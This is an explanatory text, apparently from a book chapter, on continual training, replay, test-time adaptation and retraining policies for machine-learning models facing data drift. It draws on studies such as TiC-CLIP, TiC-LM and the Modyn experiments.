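If developers retrain on everything collected so far, each new model costs more than the last. Suppose one year's data takes an amount of computing C. After t years a new model costs tC, so T yearly models cost

C(1 + 2 + … + T) = CT(T + 1)/2.

Continuing from last year's model takes only C each year, or TC in total. The saving is a factor of (T + 1)/2, which is 2.5 for four yearly models and 4 for seven.

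Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, tested whether the cheaper models are as good. They dated 12.7 billion pairs of images and captions by the first Common Crawl snapshot that contained each pair, and grouped them into seven periods ending in 2022. They then updated CLIP models once per period. These are percentage scores from one of their larger experiments:

| Training | Relative cost | ImageNet | Matching captions, current period | Matching captions, earlier periods |
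|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued on new data only | 1 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 52.6 |
| Continued on new and all old data | 1 | 48.9 | 57.3 | 62.1 |
| The same, with more computing | 1.5 | 53.0 | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| From scratch each time | 4 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 64.3 |

Mixing old data into an update is called replay. With 50% more computing, replay came within 1.3 points of retraining on all three measures and still used 2.7 times less computing than retraining.

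How much a model needs updating depends on the task. OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data ends in 2020, did about 8% worse than newer models at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022. The gap was widest for captions that mention COVID-19. For recognizing ordinary objects, the gap averaged only about 1%, though it reached about 4% for motor vehicles.

### A language model updated 113 times

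Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, ran a similar test on text, using 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024. They removed duplicates only within each snapshot, because a page with one corrected fact can look like a duplicate of its older version. They also left out a commonly used quality filter, because it had been trained on text from all the years and would have leaked information about the future.

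They trained a model with three billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it once for each of the other 113. Each of the larger runs used 440 billion tokens in total, which left about 2.9 billion for each update. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one for every two years of data. Together these used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many.

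Much depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate helps a model learn new text but also overwrites more of what it learned before. Li and colleagues compared four schedules:

- Cyclic cosine raises the rate at the start of each monthly update and then lowers it along a cosine curve.
- The autoregressive version also lowers the peak from one month to the next, roughly in proportion to 1/t.
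- A reciprocal square-root schedule lowers the rate slowly over the whole run, with a faster drop at the end of each month.
- Schedule-Free needs no planned decay, because it averages the weights from successive steps.

With a cyclic cosine schedule, the best peak learning rate for the monthly updates was one thirtieth of the peak in the first training run. Garg and colleagues had found it best to keep the same peak for every yearly update. The results probably differ because the language model's updates were smaller and far more frequent.

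Replay needs a rule for dividing up each month's tokens. If update t uses B tokens and a share α comes from the newest snapshot, then

tokens from the newest snapshot = αB

tokens from each earlier snapshot = (1 − α)B/(t − 1).

At the 101st snapshot, with B = 2.9 billion tokens and α = 1/2, the update uses 1.45 billion new tokens and 14.5 million from each of the 100 earlier snapshots. If α is 1/t, every snapshot supplies about 29 million tokens, so only about 1% of the update is new.

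The table shows results for the 440-billion-token runs on held-out web pages. Each score is the model's log perplexity minus that of a model trained from scratch on all the snapshots. Lower is better, and 0.08 means perplexity was about 8% higher.

| Training | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic cosine, new text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Cyclic cosine with falling peaks | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
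| Replay, α = 1/t | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, α = 1/2 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, α = 1/2, with falling peaks | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Seven models from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Without replay, the model learned each new month well but forgot earlier ones. Replay with falling learning-rate peaks almost matched the retrained models on older pages and beat them on pages from the same month, using 2.6 times less compute. Penalties against forgetting helped less. EWC, which Wild-Time also tested, scored 0.055 on earlier months, and LwF, which discourages changes in the model's outputs, made no difference.

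The comparison favours continual training in two ways. The retrained models were up to two years old when tested on the "same" month, and the last of them was trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continually trained model. When limited to 220 billion tokens, the same continual method scored 0.025 on earlier months and 0.055 on the same month, both worse than the retrained models' scores. A developer who needs only one up-to-date model in 2024 could therefore train it from scratch for half the cost of the 440-billion-token run. Continual training saves money for a developer who needs a usable model throughout the eleven years.

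The methods scored almost the same on later months, with perplexity around 16% to 18% higher than that of a model also trained on text from those months. Updating brings a model up to date, but none of these methods made the updated model age much more slowly.

Hardly any of this shows up on standard tests of general ability. On 22 such tasks, the final model with replay and falling learning-rate peaks averaged 49.3%, against 50.6% for the model trained from scratch on all the data. The model trained only on the 2013 snapshot averaged 48.5%.

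### When old text helps and when it hurts

Replay helps on general web text partly because the test includes old pages. Newer snapshots cover different sites and wording, so a model trained only on them gradually loses what it learned about the older ones. On particular subjects the effect can go either way. These are same-month scores, measured as before, for models trained with cyclic cosine:

| Test text | New text only | Replay, α = 1/2 | Replay, α = 1/t |
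|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

A correct answer to a mathematics question from 2014 is still correct ten years later, and Li and colleagues found that snapshots from before February 2016 were the most useful for mathematics. NumPy, a library for numerical computing, dates from 1995 and is most prominent in the early snapshots. Without replay of older data, the model's performance on NumPy's documentation improved until 2016 and then declined.

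PyTorch, a machine-learning library, came out in 2016. Snapshots from before then contain nothing about it, so replaying them uses tokens that could have gone to newer pages. With α = 1/t, the newest snapshots also get a smaller share each month, so this setting does worst. Li and colleagues suggest an α of about one half, or slightly more, as a compromise for a model that must cover many subjects.

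The model needed little replay of older data to retain facts from Wikipedia. Even when it trained only on new snapshots, it often predicted a given month's Wikipedia text best several years after training on that month's snapshot. One likely reason is that new snapshots contain many old pages and copies of them, which already provide some replay.

### Updates that made no difference

In *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found that continual training had no benefit for language models' performance on social-media tasks. They tested a series of models that other researchers had updated every three months with 4.2 million new tweets. The first model's data ended in 2019, and the eleventh update was in September 2022.

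After fine-tuning on seven kinds of tweet classification, such as detecting irony or hate speech, the 2019 model had an average F1 of 64.3. Every later model averaged 0.2 to 1.0 points lower. BERTweet-large, a bigger model trained on tweets and never updated, averaged 66.6. Fine-tuning it produced an estimated 0.43 kg of carbon dioxide. The eleven updates brought the total for the last model to 80 kg, about as much as driving 745 km. The emissions figures exclude the original pretraining of all the models.

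The test data is probably the main reason the results differ from those of *TiC-LM*. All seven tasks used tweets from before the first model's training data ended, so training on later tweets could do little to improve the results. Li and colleagues tested each update on text from its own month. They also measured word prediction, which directly reflects new names and phrases, while a tweet classifier learns much of what it needs from labelled examples. The party classifier in *Time Waits for No One!* likewise improved far more with new labels than with extra training on new tweets.

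Attanasio and colleagues ran one test with newer data, 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election. The model updated with tweets up to the end of that year did worst. They suggest that the large number of tweets after the election hurt its performance. This is only one small dataset, but it shows that matching the dates of the training and test data doesn't always improve a model.

Updating a model without new labels may help only once the gap between the training data and the new data is large. Nylund and colleagues used time vectors from unlabelled tweets to update a party classifier trained on 2015 data. Even with the best setting for each year, the T5-large model's score fell for 2016 and 2017 and rose for 2019 and 2020.

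### Looking up current documents

Retrieval gives a model new information without changing the model itself. Software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds passages from them to the model's input. An old model can then answer a question about yesterday's election if the search finds a good report of it. Like putting a date in the question, retrieval turns concept shift into covariate shift, since the answer changes only because the input does.

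In *AusClinBench*, giving models the correct passage fixed most of their errors about Australian medical rules. A real system has to find the passage first, but the commercial chatbots that researchers tested on emerging news in 2026 still answered most questions correctly.

A model may also fail to use the information it is given. The small models that could name the year stated in their instructions rarely changed their verb tenses to match. A retrieval system could similarly repeat a new fact when asked for it directly, but then reason from the old one. Retrieval is also of little use for an image classifier or a malware detector, because their errors don't come from missing facts that could be looked up.

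### Self-training when change is gradual

New inputs usually arrive before their labels do. In self-training, a model labels the new inputs, and developers train the next model on those labels. This works only if most of those labels are right. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) showed that adapting to the change in small steps can help.

In one experiment with the American yearbook portraits, only the 2,000 oldest, from 1905 to 1935, had labels. A classifier trained on these was 98% accurate on portraits from the same years but 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the newest portraits raised that to 77%. Accuracy reached 84% when the model was instead self-trained on 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between, one group at a time in date order.

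Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast errors can build up. Let ρ be the furthest that any example moves in one step, and let 1/R be the margin, the distance that the model tries to keep between examples and its decision boundary. After T steps,

loss ≤ β^(T+1) × (starting loss + sampling error), where β = 2/(1 − ρR).

If examples move by half the margin at each step, then ρR = 0.5 and β = 4. With unlimited unlabelled data and a starting loss of 0.001, the bound after three steps is 4⁴ × 0.001 = 0.256. β is at least 2 even for tiny movements, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. The loss may grow more slowly in practice, but Kumar and colleagues constructed an example in which it grows exponentially.

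The proof assumes that label frequencies stay the same and that some simple rule still separates the classes at every step. It also requires regularization, here a limit on the size of the model's weights. A model already fits its own predictions, so without this limit there is no error for training to correct. Removing regularization lowered accuracy on the portraits from 84% to 77%.

Self-training can't correct a label that has changed its meaning. If a classifier assigns every title containing "neural network attack" to computer security, its guesses for new titles will repeat the mistake, and training on those guesses will reinforce it.

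### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use, using the unlabelled inputs it is processing. TENT, a well-known method, makes the model's predictions more confident by adjusting a small set of weights to lower the entropy of those predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each class.

A model can be confident and wrong. If it labels every image "bus" with a probability of 1, its predictions have zero entropy, the lowest possible value. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes this kind of collapse, in which accumulated errors lead a model to predict only a few classes for all inputs.

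Whether a model collapses depends on the method and the length of the test. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) adapted models trained on photographs to paintings, clip art and sketches, repeating the sequence several times. TENT quickly got worse, while CoTTA, which ties its updates to more stable knowledge, kept improving. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in TENT or two other methods over 256 batches of corrupted images, though that is a short run compared with months of use. TENT's accuracy on one kind of noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned after 160 batches of other kinds.

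Many methods try to prevent collapse with a "teacher", a second copy of the model that guides the updates. The teacher is often a moving average of the adapting model, so it slowly picks up the same errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that moving-average teachers fail over long runs and that a fixed teacher often prevents collapse, though adaptation can be slower.

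Another option is to restore the original model from time to time. A full reset removes useful learning as well as errors, and it may come too early or too late if it follows a fixed schedule. Lim and colleagues therefore choose when to reset, and which parts of the model to reset, according to the risk of collapse. Hoang, Vo and Do instead adjust the updates when the model starts to diverge (*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, 2023). According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), how long to keep an update should depend on how closely new inputs resemble earlier ones and how much harm a bad update would do.

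### When an update is worth its cost

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the decision as a total cost. Suppose a model makes N predictions per period, each error costs e, and retraining costs c. Over T periods with r retrainings,

total cost = eN(αr + Σ error rate in each period), where α = c/(eN).

This α is a cost ratio, unrelated to the replay share. If retraining costs $9,000 and a model makes 100,000 predictions a month at $1 per error, then α = 0.09. Retraining pays for itself if the monthly reductions in error rate before the next update add up to more than nine percentage points, such as three points a month for four months.

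A drift detector, which signals when data or errors have changed by more than chance would explain, does not account for these costs. On electricity price data, the best schedule in hindsight had no retrainings when α was 0.9 and an average of 5.6 when α was 0.1. ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer parts of a sliding window, triggered an average of one retraining in both cases.

Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the error rates of current and future models from those of past models, and retrains if that looks cheaper than keeping the current model. It retrained an average of 0.1 times when retraining was expensive and 2.5 times when it was cheap. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, but an earlier method that also considers cost did slightly better on the seventh, which covers flight delays, despite the abstract's claim that the new method consistently wins.

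### Schedules and alarms

Böther and colleagues (2023) used *Modyn*, a system for running and comparing update policies, to test several rules on the yearbook portraits. Each update trained the model further on the portraits that had arrived since the previous update.

| Rule for updating | Updates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% |
| Drift alarm with automatic threshold | 14 | 92.7% |
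| Drift alarm with fixed threshold | 8 | 90.1% |

The alarms needed no labels because they compared the model's internal representations of recent and earlier portraits. The automatic version triggered an update when the difference was among the largest 5% of recent values. It performed almost as well as yearly updating, with less than a fifth as many updates. But a fixed schedule with a similar number of updates, one every five years or roughly 15 in all, reached 92.4%, only about 0.3 points below the automatic alarm.

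Fixed schedules did better still in a simulation by Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*. A simple linear model classified a stream of 10,000 examples, and the correct rule changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new model took some time to come into use. These are the average accuracies after the change:

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
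|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often reacted to random noise and used up its retrainings before the real change. ADWIN missed most gradual changes because the error rate never jumped enough to trigger it. The threshold's lead under recurring change was too small to be statistically significant. If a new model takes 520 steps to train and install, a schedule that calls for one every 500 steps will skip every second update.

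When the model also learned a little from each new example, the choice of retraining policy made little difference. All four policies averaged between 77.1% and 77.4%, including the one that never retrained. The result may not hold for larger models, which can respond differently to small updates. It also depends on labels arriving immediately after each prediction.

### Waiting for labels

Labels often arrive late, and then neither an error threshold nor learning from each example can respond in time. At Hand's bank, both would have lagged two years behind the customers. Alarms based only on the inputs can respond at once, but they can't distinguish changes that hurt accuracy from changes that don't. Dasari found that 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly in a set of 590,000 card transactions, yet a fraud model showed no consistent loss of accuracy. An input alarm could have triggered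 unnecessary retraining there, and it could also miss pure concept shift.

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) presents a policy that learns from delayed results. At each step, it chooses whether to fine-tune the model or wait, based on signs of drift, recent performance and the expected cost of an update. A cautious version of the policy outperformed a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, so its advantage came from the timing of the updates.
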